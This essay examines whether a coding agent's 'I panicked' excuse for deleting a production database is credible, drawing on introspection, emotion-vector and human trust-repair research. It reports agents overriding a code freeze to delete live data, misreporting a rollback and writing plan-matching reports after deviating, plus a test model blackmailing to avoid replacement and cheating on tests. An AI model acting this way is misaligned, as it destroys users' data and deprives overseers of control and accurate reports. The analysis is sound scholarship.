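| It "panicked" | Nothing in an ordinary log |

A log could show whether the freeze order was in the agent's transcript. If the software never loaded the project file containing the order, the agent didn't "ignore" it, and the fault lies in how the product handles instructions. If the order was there, the log shows that it failed to stop the agent but not why.

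The "instead of thinking" part of the agent's account can also be partly checked. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent wrote none before the deletion, that would support its account. But agents run thousands of harmless commands without writing any reasoning, so the lack of it wouldn't show that the agent panicked.

Without a log, users have only the agent's summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with their logs across 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and this share was no higher in sessions where a person later had to correct the work. A low share is partly reasonable, since reports can sensibly leave out routine steps. But when agents departed from their stated plans, their final reports increasingly resembled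 the plan, which is more troubling. Users who rely on the report may therefore learn least about the sessions in which the agent departed from its plan.

The study doesn't show how often reports contain false claims. It used an AI judge to try to measure this, but the judge accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a human coder with the same logs accepted only 36. The study draws no conclusions from the judge's verdicts. The reports were also routine, and an agent may write differently when a user accuses it of destroying his data.

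### Whether explanations reveal causes

People are often wrong about why they act. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered.

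The same doubt applies to part of a human excuse. When the engineer says "I panicked", she claims that she felt panic and that the panic made her run the command. People can usually tell when they are frightened, and Nisbett and Wilson did not deny this. Her claim about the cause is less certain, and when an agent gives such an excuse, both claims are in doubt.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other grounds for the answer. Newer models generate much longer reasoning, but the problem remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt.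 The models used the hints, but their reasoning usually did not mention them.

A model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by deleting one step at a time to see whether the answer changed. For most of the 16 models it rarely did, so most of the steps weren't needed to reach the answer. But for OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions.

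That test works because the reasoning comes before the answer. An explanation that an agent generates after deleting a database can't have caused the deletion, so researchers can't test it by removing it and running the command again, but they can ask whether it helps to predict what the model does in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations help on average. About 7% of those from leading models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, against about 15% for two small models. So it would be a mistake to dismiss everything an agent generates about itself. "I panicked" might be a useful clue that the agent behaves badly when a database unexpectedly looks empty, even if it poorly describes what happened inside the model.

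### Whether a model can detect its own state

To test whether a model can detect its own state, researchers need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, therefore created the state. He recorded the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect an injected thought.

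The low rate of false alarms is impressive, but it depended on the question. When Lindsey asked simply "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered yes in 20% of cases with no injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept. A user who has just lost a database asks a much more leading question than either of Lindsey's.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to questioning an agent after an accident. He forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he had planted the matching concept in its earlier activations, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, as an honest answer to "did you mean to?" must. The experiment also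 shows that a model can, in a sense sincerely, claim an intention that someone else planted.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that researchers have read too much into such results. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations directly. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models' reports may therefore have reflected only that something was unusual. Lindsey tested Claude models, which outsiders can't test in this way, so the criticism may not fully apply to them. If it does, an agent might be able to report that something was unusual when it deleted a database, but not identify it as panic.

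Training also changes what models report about their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. After that training, the false alarms stopped, but the model detected only 10.8% of real injections. When researchers removed the part of its activity that makes it refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms on 7.3% of trials. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts had suppressed accurate reports. A developer's choices can therefore make a model too reluctant or too willing to report an internal state.

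### Whether anything in a model resembles panic

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded its activations as it processed the stories, and subtracted what all the emotions had in common to get a pattern for each one. The pattern for "afraid" makes words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely, and it grows stronger when a user reports taking a more dangerous dose of a painkiller.

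The researchers also used steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern to see what changes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it.

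The coding test is closer to what agents do at work. The model had to pass tests that it could not pass honestly. The "desperate" pattern rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the cheat worked. Strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more often.

These findings make "I panicked" more believable than it was in July 2025. A model can have an internal pattern that resembles a human emotion in its triggers and effects, and this pattern can make the model more likely to act in ways its developer wants it to avoid. Such a pattern might well be active in an agent that encounters an apparently empty database.

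Claude's emotion patterns don't show that the model feels anything, as Anthropic states. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that an emotion in an animal reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's patterns change its output without doing this. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a model can also represent someone else's fear, such as a user's or a fictional character's. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters to the text at that moment. So a strong "afraid" pattern just before a deletion could reflect the user's alarm in the previous message.

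An agent's words may also fail to show whether it has such a state. With the "desperate" pattern strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning read as calm and methodical. An agent in that condition would leave a transcript with no sign of panic. An agent could also delete a database without that pattern active and later say that it had panicked, because people explain their own mistakes that way.

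The strength of "I panicked" as evidence depends on how much more often agents say it when they are in a panic-like state than when they aren't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent was in such a state. If accused agents say "I panicked" in 30% of cases with the state and 25% without it, hearing it should raise her estimate only to about 23%. If the rates are 30% and 3%, her estimate should rise to about 71%. These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The evidence on leading questions suggests that the first calculation is closer to the truth.

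The developer could get better evidence than the agent's own answer by running the saved transcript through the same model, measuring the "afraid" and "desperate" patterns just before the command, and testing whether strengthening "calm" makes the deletion less likely. The public record of the Replit incident contains no such measurement, and the agent ran on older Claude models than the one Anthropic studied. The agent may have panicked, but there is little evidence of this beyond its own statement.

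### The dilemma about excusing an agent

Suppose, though, that the measurement came back positive. It still wouldn't follow that the agent has an excuse. A dog may panic during a thunderstorm and wreck a sofa, and the panic explains the damage, but the owner doesn't excuse the dog because she never held it morally responsible. For panic to excuse, it has to interfere with an ability to recognise and act on good reasons. This leads to a dilemma:

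1. An excuse reduces the blame of someone who is otherwise a proper target of blame.
2. Panic excuses an act only if it disrupts the actor's ability to respond to moral reasons.
3. Either the agent has that ability or it does not.
4. If it does, it may be a proper target of blame, and "I panicked" could be a real excuse.
5. If it does not, it is exempt from blame, and "I panicked" excuses nothing.

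Panic can excuse an agent only if it makes sense to blame the agent at all, so anyone who thinks it absurd to blame software has to give up the excuse. People who do offer it have to accept that others may blame the agent for whatever the panic doesn't cover. In the Replit case, this would include the agent's false statement about the rollback, which it made after the emergency was over.

One reply is that feelings don't matter. Sliwa's theory requires only that something kept a good intention from guiding the act, and an internal pattern might do that in an agent that feels nothing. This reply seems right but incomplete. Anyone who gives it must accept that the agent had a morally adequate intention, which makes the agent look like a proper target of blame. The reply also leaves open whether the pattern removes the agent's control or only changes its choice.

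Anthropic's results on that question are mixed. When the researchers made the "anger" pattern very strong, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. By Holton and Shute's test, this looks like a real loss of control. With the "desperate" pattern, the model could cheat calmly and methodically, which is more like giving in to temptation, and that does not excuse a person. If the Replit agent was in this second kind of state, it would have been more accurate for it to say "I wanted to fix the problem and took a shortcut".

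A more promising reply is that the ability comes in degrees. Parents blame a ten-year-old for some things and not others, and an agent might likewise be partly responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful. They think a society could hold an AI system culpable without deciding that it is conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused.

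Treating an agent as partly responsible makes the dilemma less severe, but it doesn't make the excuse more useful. If the agent can bear only a little blame, its panic can remove only that little. The comparison with a ship supports the excuse even less, because a court that seizes a ship does not consider the ship's state of mind. A society that sanctioned agents on the same grounds would have no reason to ask whether they had panicked.

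In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence while people set its goals and limits. The term doesn't assume that the system is morally responsible. It seems to fit today's coding agents better than the comparison with a ten-year-old, who can come to resent an unfair accusation and care about making amends. If the term does fit better, these agents are exempt from blame for what they do.

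People can also treat "I panicked" as a fault report instead of an excuse. It would then mean something like "when queries unexpectedly return nothing, this product may run destructive commands without checking". A fault report can be useful even if the agent has no insight into itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints a warning whenever a number inside a model gets too high. The warning could be perfectly reliable even though the rule involves no understanding.

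Reading the agent's account as a fault report avoids the dilemma, because it treats the agent like a warning light, which nobody needs to blame or excuse. It also fits the evidence that explanations help to predict behaviour on average. But a fault report has to be checked against the log, and it doesn't excuse the harm. Once a company knows about a fault, people will ask who should have found it and who is going to fix it.

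### What follows for the deployer

If an excuse is personal, as Fletcher held, an agent's excuse doesn't also excuse its deployer. Even if the Replit agent panicked, nobody has suggested that Replit's managers were panicking when they made the earlier decision to use one database for development and live data, and they need their own reason for that decision.

In *Cordas*, the taxi case, the defendant was the taxi company, Peerless Transportation, and it won because its driver had faced a gunman. So an employer can sometimes benefit from what happened to the person it put to work. But the court found that the driver had not been careless, so the company had no careless act to answer for, whereas the agent admits in its statement that it acted wrongly. And if Peerless had sent the driver out with faulty brakes, the gunman would not have been a defense to a claim about the brakes.

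A deployer can have its own excuse. It might say that it could not have foreseen the failure, or that the developer misled it about the agent's safeguards, as Crane says Cursor misled PocketOS. The agent's statement could support such a claim, but the deployer still has to show what it knew and what it could have done.

A company that gives an agent access to live data only has to foresee that the agent may sometimes run the wrong command, whether because of panic, a misread result or a bad guess. Separate databases and working backups protect customers in all of these cases. This weakens the excuse "We could not have foreseen that it would panic", even though Replit could hardly have known in July 2025 about research that Anthropic published the following April. In the terms of the Path Model, the deployer had the capacity to prevent the harm without understanding its cause, and its control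 over the agent's access is a good reason to think that it also had the obligation.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a similar point in a proposal for future law. The proposal would tie every AI action to a human owner, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The agent's state of mind would then matter mainly as a hazard the owner should have managed.

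Companies have different duties because they can do different things to prevent harm. Anthropic suggests that a spike in activation patterns linked to panic or desperation could give early warning that a model is about to misbehave. Only a company with access to the model's activations, usually its developer, can watch for that. A small deployer such as PocketOS can't, but it can limit what the agent can delete and keep backups elsewhere.

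The deployer cannot cite panic as an excuse if the agent's statement is false, and if the statement is true, the deployer now knows of a hazard in a system it chose to put into service. Suppose Replit had accepted the panic explanation, changed nothing and returned the agent to work with the same access. After a second deletion, Lemkin could have quoted the first apology to show that the company had been warned.

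## How people respond when a machine explains, excuses or apologises

Most people who read an agent's account of a deletion have no log to check it against, so the account may sway them whether or not it is true. Psychologists and robotics researchers have studied how such accounts influence people for well over a decade. They have a machine fail or break a rule, vary what it says afterwards, and compare how people react. Most of the machines have been robots, and the stakes have usually been much lower than in a database deletion, with people losing a few points in a game.

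Researchers have measured several reactions to machines' explanations, excuses and apologies. If a shop's agent deletes a customer's order history and then apologises warmly, the customer may like the agent more but still not trust it with her next order. She may also blame the agent a little and the shop a great deal. An apology could change any one of these judgements without changing the others, so researchers can't tell from an experiment on trust whom people blame. When they vary the machine's words, they usually measure trust in the machine and hardly ever ask about the company behind it.

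### Justifying an act and merely explaining it

Phillips and Malle (2025) reported three experiments with 3,596 participants in total in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. They started from the problem that a robot working among people will sometimes have to break one norm to follow another, and somebody will disapprove whichever it breaks.

In their usage, an explanation gives the reason the robot acted, and a justification also identifies the norms and values that the action upheld. If a robot had deleted the customer records to stop a thief, "I deleted them because someone was copying them" would be an explanation. Adding that customers' privacy matters more than keeping the data would make it a justification. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even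 among participants who morally disagreed with the robot's action.

Those participants still blamed the robot. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame a robot for a particular act while appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. People can do both because blame is about what the robot did and trust is about what it will do next. Suppose a doctor breaks a patient's confidence to warn his wife about an infection. You may think the doctor was wrong to tell her, but the doctor's reason shows that she weighed the patient's privacy against his wife's health. If the doctor gave no reason, you might suspect that she gossips about all her patients.

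An experiment with thousands of participants can detect small effects, so a reliable result may still be small. An earlier project, reported in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021), found much less. A robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to its own interests, other people's interests, or what was good, logical or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, its choice of reason had no significant effect on their judgements. When they met it in person, they held it less responsible if it called its behaviour normal, but only when the behaviour concerned liberty and oppression. With so many comparisons, that single result could easily be chance. The two projects may still be compatible, because the robot gave some kind of reason in all five frames. Perhaps people care more about whether a robot can justify itself at all than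 about which value it appeals to.

By Phillips and Malle's definitions, "I panicked" is at most an explanation, because it does not uphold any value. Their results therefore give no direct reason to expect it to reduce blame.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, came closer to comparing an excuse with a justification. Participants took part in a simulated military mission with a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated its ability, its benevolence (whether it cared about their welfare) and its integrity. The error explanation repaired all three ratings, but the choice explanation repaired only ability. It made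 no difference whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot.

"I failed to detect it" is an excuse based on ignorance, and here it worked better than an appeal to the mission. That doesn't contradict Phillips and Malle, who compared justifications with explanations. The two explanations in the military task described different events, and a partner that knowingly accepts a risk on your behalf may well do it again, so it makes sense to trust it less than one that missed something. The result suggests that an agent would keep more trust by reporting "I did not see the freeze order" than "I saw it, but repairing the database came first", whichever was true. However, Kox and colleagues measured trustworthiness, and a participant could trust the partner again while still blaming it for the hazard.

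### Taking the blame or passing it on

In an early experiment by Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010, *Critic, compatriot, or chump*), participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed badly and then blamed the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted strongly and consistently against the robot that blamed them, and they preferred the robot that blamed itself to the other two.

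van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021), in *I think you are doing a bad job!*, tested whether it matters who is really at fault. Sixty people on a university campus each played a game with Pepper, a humanoid robot, taking turns to count objects in pictures. The team always came sixth, and the score screen showed either the participant or Pepper as the weaker player. Pepper then blamed either itself ("I think I am doing a bad job") or the participant, and for half the participants the screen contradicted it.

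Participants who heard Pepper blame itself found its character more trustworthy, thought it much friendlier, and were more willing to work with it again. The target of the blame accounted for 13.5% of the variation in trust in Pepper's character, 26.2% in friendliness and 10.8% in willingness to work together. The target had no significant effect on how reliable participants thought Pepper was, or on how often they adopted its answers in a second round. Whether Pepper's statement was true had no significant effect of its own on any measure. Almost everyone Pepper blamed was indignant, including people who had in fact played worse.

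If people react to coding agents in the same way, the PocketOS confession could have made the agent seem more decent without making it seem more reliable, even if PocketOS or Railway was more at fault. But the stakes in the experiment were a lottery for two €10 gift cards. And with 30 people on each side of a comparison, an experiment will often miss effects smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so a modest effect on perceived reliability could have gone undetected.

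People seem to respond better when a machine blames the circumstances than when it blames the user. In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021), participants made 40 investment choices with help from an artificial adviser. After giving bad advice, the adviser apologised and blamed either itself (an internal cause) or the environment (an external cause). The internal cause repaired trust better when the adviser was humanlike, and the external cause worked better when it was machinelike. In a later stock-market game with 150 participants, *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023), trust fell less after an apology with an external cause. This experiment also varied whether participants thought of an AI system's ability as fixed or able to grow, and trust recovered most when they thought of it as fixed and heard the external cause.

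These results may differ from those favouring self-blaming robots because of who else could be blamed. In Groom's and van der Hoorn's studies, the alternative to the robot blaming itself was blaming the participant, or a team that included the participant, whereas the adviser could blame something outside both itself and the participant. People may therefore have preferred self-blaming robots because they dislike being blamed themselves, rather than because they especially like machines that accept blame.

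Kim and Song's first result doesn't clearly predict which apology would work better for a coding agent. The agent could give an internal cause ("I panicked") or an external one ("the database tool reported no changes"). It is machinelike in having no face or voice, but humanlike in writing in the first person about its own judgement and regrets, so the better apology would depend on which traits a user noticed more. Both experiments measured trust in an adviser, so they can't show whether pointing to an outside cause shifts blame onto a company.

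### Apologies, denials and pleas of accident

A well-known 2004 experiment by Kim and three colleagues (who did not run the investment studies) compared apologies with denials made by a person. Participants played hiring managers and watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. They trusted her more when she apologised if the accusation was that she had not known the tax code, but more when she denied it if the accusation was that she had done it deliberately. The usual explanation is that people infer little about someone's competence from one mistake but a lot about her integrity from one dishonest act, so admitting the dishonest act damages trust more.

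*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) adapted this for a robot called Echo. Each of 82 participants played ten rounds of a shooting game against it. Echo promised never to use a weapon that froze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, but used it in the third round. It immediately made the move sound either accidental or deliberate, and after the round it either apologised or denied using the weapon. In the next round, participants could freeze Echo.

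| Echo's first remark | Its statement after the round | Participants who froze Echo in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Apology, accepting fault | 14.3% |
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Denial: "It wasn't my fault" | 28.6% |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Apology for breaking its promise | 30.0% |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Denial that it broke its promise | 60.0% |

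Freezing Echo was a real punishment because participants gave up points to do it. Using the blaster instead earned them about 90 points on average, compared with 58 during a freeze. Some wrote that they wanted to get even with Echo for lying.

Among participants who heard the excuse "I hit the wrong button", 21.4% retaliated at the first opportunity, compared with 45.0% of those who heard Echo gloat. The two groups no longer differed significantly at the second and third opportunities. This is unusually good evidence that an excuse can briefly protect a machine, because the study measured what people did as well as what they said.

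On a seven-point trust scale, Echo scored 3.54 when it said the act was an accident and apologised, 2.73 when it said the act was an accident and then denied doing it, and 2.88 when it gloated and then apologised. The first score was 0.89 standard deviations above the second and 0.66 above the third. Participants who heard Echo gloat and then deny the act punished it most, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from any other group's. So even with a single machine, the people who punish it most do not necessarily trust it least. Sebo and colleagues suggest that participants froze Echo on a gut reaction and answered the questionnaire after more thought.

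Sebo and colleagues had programmed Echo to break its promise, so its excuse, "I hit the wrong button", was false, and the experimenters had arranged the betrayal. Participants punished Echo anyway. This only loosely resembles the worry about deployers, because participants did not know about the script and could not punish the experimenters during the game. Most participants agreed in the questionnaire that Echo had lied, but the questionnaire did not ask about whoever had built or programmed Echo.

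Newer studies partly support these findings. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust, while failures of competence harmed trust in the robot's performance. After both kinds of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. Kox and colleagues also point out that earlier robot studies had conflicting results on whether denial is a suitable response to failures of integrity. The advantage of apologising for an honest mistake seems better supported, although Sebo's groups of about 20 people were too small to reliably detect anything but large differences.

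Compensation may work better than anything the machine says. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), participants worked online with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust and then sent a message meant to repair it. Compensation was the most effective response, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot and reducing discomfort. A coding agent can sometimes restore the files it deleted, but only a company can issue a refund. If the finding carries over to coding agents, the best response to a serious deletion would involve the company, as when Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund.

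Researchers use the word "explanation" inconsistently, which makes their results harder to combine. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a task in which a robot loaded boxes and deliberately picked some wrong ones. Its explanation was "I see that was the wrong serial number", and this did more for its perceived integrity than an apology, a denial or a promise. But that sentence is closer to a confession, because it identifies the error without explaining why the robot chose the wrong box. An AI agent that identifies the exact command it ran might gain the same credit without mentioning panic.

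### Apologies from chatbots

The studies so far mostly used robots with bodies or simulated partners. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, studied a chatbot's text, which is closer to what Lemkin and Crane read. They showed 162 participants conversations between a fictional user, Alice, and a chatbot that made one of three errors. It gave a reservation time without allowing for the time zone, invented a citation, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving. Participants made 1,326 choices between two apologies.

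A rote apology was just "I'm sorry" and the corrected answer. An explanatory apology added a cause, such as the time difference or the patterns in the chatbot's training data. In an empathic apology, the chatbot acknowledged how the error might have harmed Alice.

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies and liked rote ones least. For the time-zone error, they clearly preferred the explanatory apology. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathetic one, and the explanatory apology did no better than the rote one. For the invented citation, no preference was statistically significant.

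About half of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation itself, but about 12% of those who rejected one complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This complaint seems to have mattered most for the career advice, where the chatbot traced its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. Some participants thought it was justifying its sexism or deflecting blame onto the data. An explanation that sounds helpful after a scheduling error can therefore sound like an excuse after a moral one. Ignoring eleven warnings probably counts as a moral error, so a user may hear an agent's "I panicked" as an evasion.

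Participants' choice between two apologies doesn't show how much they blamed the chatbot, because someone might prefer the explanation and still blame the chatbot as much as if it had said nothing. The chatbot also fixed the problem every time, and Alice always thanked it, whereas no wording would have restored Crane's bookings.

Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study gave chatbots an average of only 2.53 out of 7 for control over and responsibility for what they do. When explaining their ratings, about 31% pointed to human control, and one wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." This suggests that many people still think of the developers even when a chatbot apologises fluently. But the researchers asked about chatbots in general and didn't test whether one apology shifted responsibility towards or away from a company more than another did.

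Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, who helped write the study, argue in *Beyond bullshit* that chatbots' apologies are empty, and see reasons to doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise at all. An agent's explanation can still be useful, but it is risky to trust the agent again because of what it said. *From Apology to Action* (2026) points out that an apology need not match what the agent does next. A user who wants to know whether an agent will delete another database would do better to check its permissions.

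### Describing a machine as if it had a mind

An agent that says it panicked describes itself as having a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) tested the effect of removing this kind of description from a story's narration. It reports seven experiments with short stories in which a robot's or a person's action had good or bad consequences. The experiments build on the side-effect effect, which is people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional, even if the actor cared about neither.

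When the stories used mental-state language, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not judge the bad ones more intentional. They rated a human's responsibility and intention higher when the consequences were bad. The researchers then removed the mental-state language and clarified the question about moral responsibility. Participants now saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, and gave more praise than blame, for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people choose charitable explanations by default when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind.

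Because the words were missing and the question was clearer at the same time, it is hard to know how much each change contributed to the reversal. The reversal also occurred for humans, so it isn't specific to machines. Still, it gives some reason to think that mental-state language can make a machine seem more responsible for harm.

The finding probably applies better to confessions than to pleas of panic. "I ignored the freeze" implies a guilty state of mind, because it suggests the agent noticed the order and disregarded it. A neutral version would be "I ran a delete command during the freeze." Panic is also a mental state, but it is involuntary, and people usually mention it to seem less guilty. The experiments therefore suggest that the PocketOS agent's "I violated every principle I was given" may have drawn more blame to the agent than a plain report would have, but they offer little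 evidence about the effect of "I panicked".

The second half of the Replit agent's sentence, "instead of thinking", may have increased the blame it received. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, compared robots that seemed to fail for lack of effort with robots that seemed to fail for lack of ability. Observers attributed significantly more agency and, to a lesser extent, more responsibility to the robots that seemed not to try. An agent that says it didn't think, or that it guessed instead of checking, sounds as if it could have done better but didn't try.

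People may also hold a machine more responsible when they believe it can feel. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), participants played a game for money with a human, a robot or a computer and sometimes received an unexpectedly small reward. Those who afterwards rated the robot as more capable of feeling also held it more responsible. The study found no such relationship for the computer, which is more like a coding agent than the robot is. It also did not vary how much feeling the robot appeared to have, so the relationship may have arisen because irritated players were more inclined to see a mind in the robot. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) adds that emotional information about a robot can make its actions seem more intentional.

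Expressive behaviour may have a similar effect. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* (2026) reports research on humanoid robots with and without social expression. People seemed to treat an expressive robot's error less as a malfunction and more as a social offence, like one person letting another down, whereas a motionless robot's error looked mechanical. An agent that writes about its panic is also being expressive, although the robots expressed themselves through their behaviour and didn't make excuses.

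### What "I panicked" might do to blame

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how much people blame the deployer when an agent uses panic, or any other emotion, as an excuse. The closest emotional statement researchers have tested is regret. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), an artificial teammate let participants down and then expressed regret, gave an explanation, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and it recovered more when the teammate also gave an explanation.

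This evidence about regret doesn't show how people respond to a plea of panic. Regret is a feeling about harm that has already happened, and someone who expresses it usually accepts the fault, whereas someone who pleads panic is claiming that it caused the harm and asking for less blame. An agent that says "I panicked and I am sorry" does both, and an experiment that tested only that sentence couldn't show which part affected people's responses.

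Listeners might not believe that the AI agent panicked. Vonasch and colleagues (2026) studied an overly generous offer, a cookie that comes with two dollars, which tends to make people suspect a catch. The person or robot making the offer justified it by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. This sounded implausible from a robot, and the implausibility made people more suspicious, less trusting and less likely to accept. "I panicked" could fail for the same reason. About two-thirds of the comments that Ashktorab's participants wrote about humanlike minds stressed that chatbots lack traits such as emotions and consciousness. But while a robot obviously can't eat a cookie, people disagree about whether an AI system can have something like fear, so the excuse may work on some listeners and annoy others. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*,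 suggest that trust-repair studies give mixed results partly because people differ in how much mind they see in a robot.

The evidence is mixed on whether listeners who believe the agent panicked will blame it less. Echo's claim that the harm was an accident halved retaliation, and panic also suggests that the agent meant no harm. But an agent that can panic can presumably feel, and the people who saw more feeling in a robot held it more responsible. In reviewing earlier work, Kox and colleagues also report that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by outcomes. If so, "I panicked" should reduce blame less for an agent than for an engineer, because it doesn't change the outcome. Kox and colleagues' own participants, however, responded to a robot's explanation of its error much as they did to a human's. The excuse could plausibly reduce or increase blame of the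 agent slightly, and the evidence is too weak for me to say which is more likely.

The effect on the deployer is harder still to predict, because blame doesn't have to move from one party to another. In an experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a moral violation led people to see more wrongness in the AI, but not in the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), average blame of an AI system differed by about 19 points between two versions of a story, while blame of its developer differed by only about 4, which was not significant. So even if saying "I panicked" greatly changed how much people blame the agent, it might not change how much they blame the deployer. Or they might blame the deployer more, for putting a system that panics in charge of live data.

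An experiment could settle much of this fairly cheaply. Participants would read about the same deletion, with the same missing safeguards, followed by one of several statements from the agent: a plain report of the command, the report plus "I made a mistake", or the report plus "I panicked". The plain report would be the baseline because an excuse usually brings new information, and comparing an excuse with silence would mix the effect of the excuse with the effect of the information. Participants should then rate the agent, developer, deployer and user on separate scales. If they had to divide 100 points among the four, any fall in the agent's share would raise somebody else's, even if participants didn't blame anybody else more.

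The experiment would also need to be much larger than most of the robot studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in blame of the deployer, researchers would need about 400 people for each statement, whereas Sebo and colleagues had about 20. If people who read "I panicked" blamed the deployer less than people who read the plain report, that would support the worry about deployers. Finding no difference in a study of that size would weaken it somewhat.

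## How people divide blame among the agent, its user and its makers

Several experiments have used short stories to measure how people divide blame when an AI system does harm and offers no excuse. They give a baseline for judging what an excuse like "I panicked" adds. Participants usually rate the people and companies in the story as well as the machine, but most studies of machine apologies and justifications did not ask for those additional ratings.

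### Who chose the harmful act

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* is the most detailed of these projects. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five studies with nearly 700 British and American participants. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the loss.

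The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Brown 45. They also rated the AI higher than Brown as a cause (80.4 against 42.2) and for foreseeing the loss (67.9 against 38.1). When participants explained their ratings, they most often mentioned intention and foresight, the AI's autonomy, and its violation of a norm.

Brown's request was innocent, so this result may show only that people blame whoever did something wrong. The second study therefore varied who chose the crime, giving the AI low, medium or high agency. In the third study, Brown and the AI swapped roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

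| Story | Blame of the AI | Blame of Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank (low AI agency) | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack (medium) | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking (high) | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

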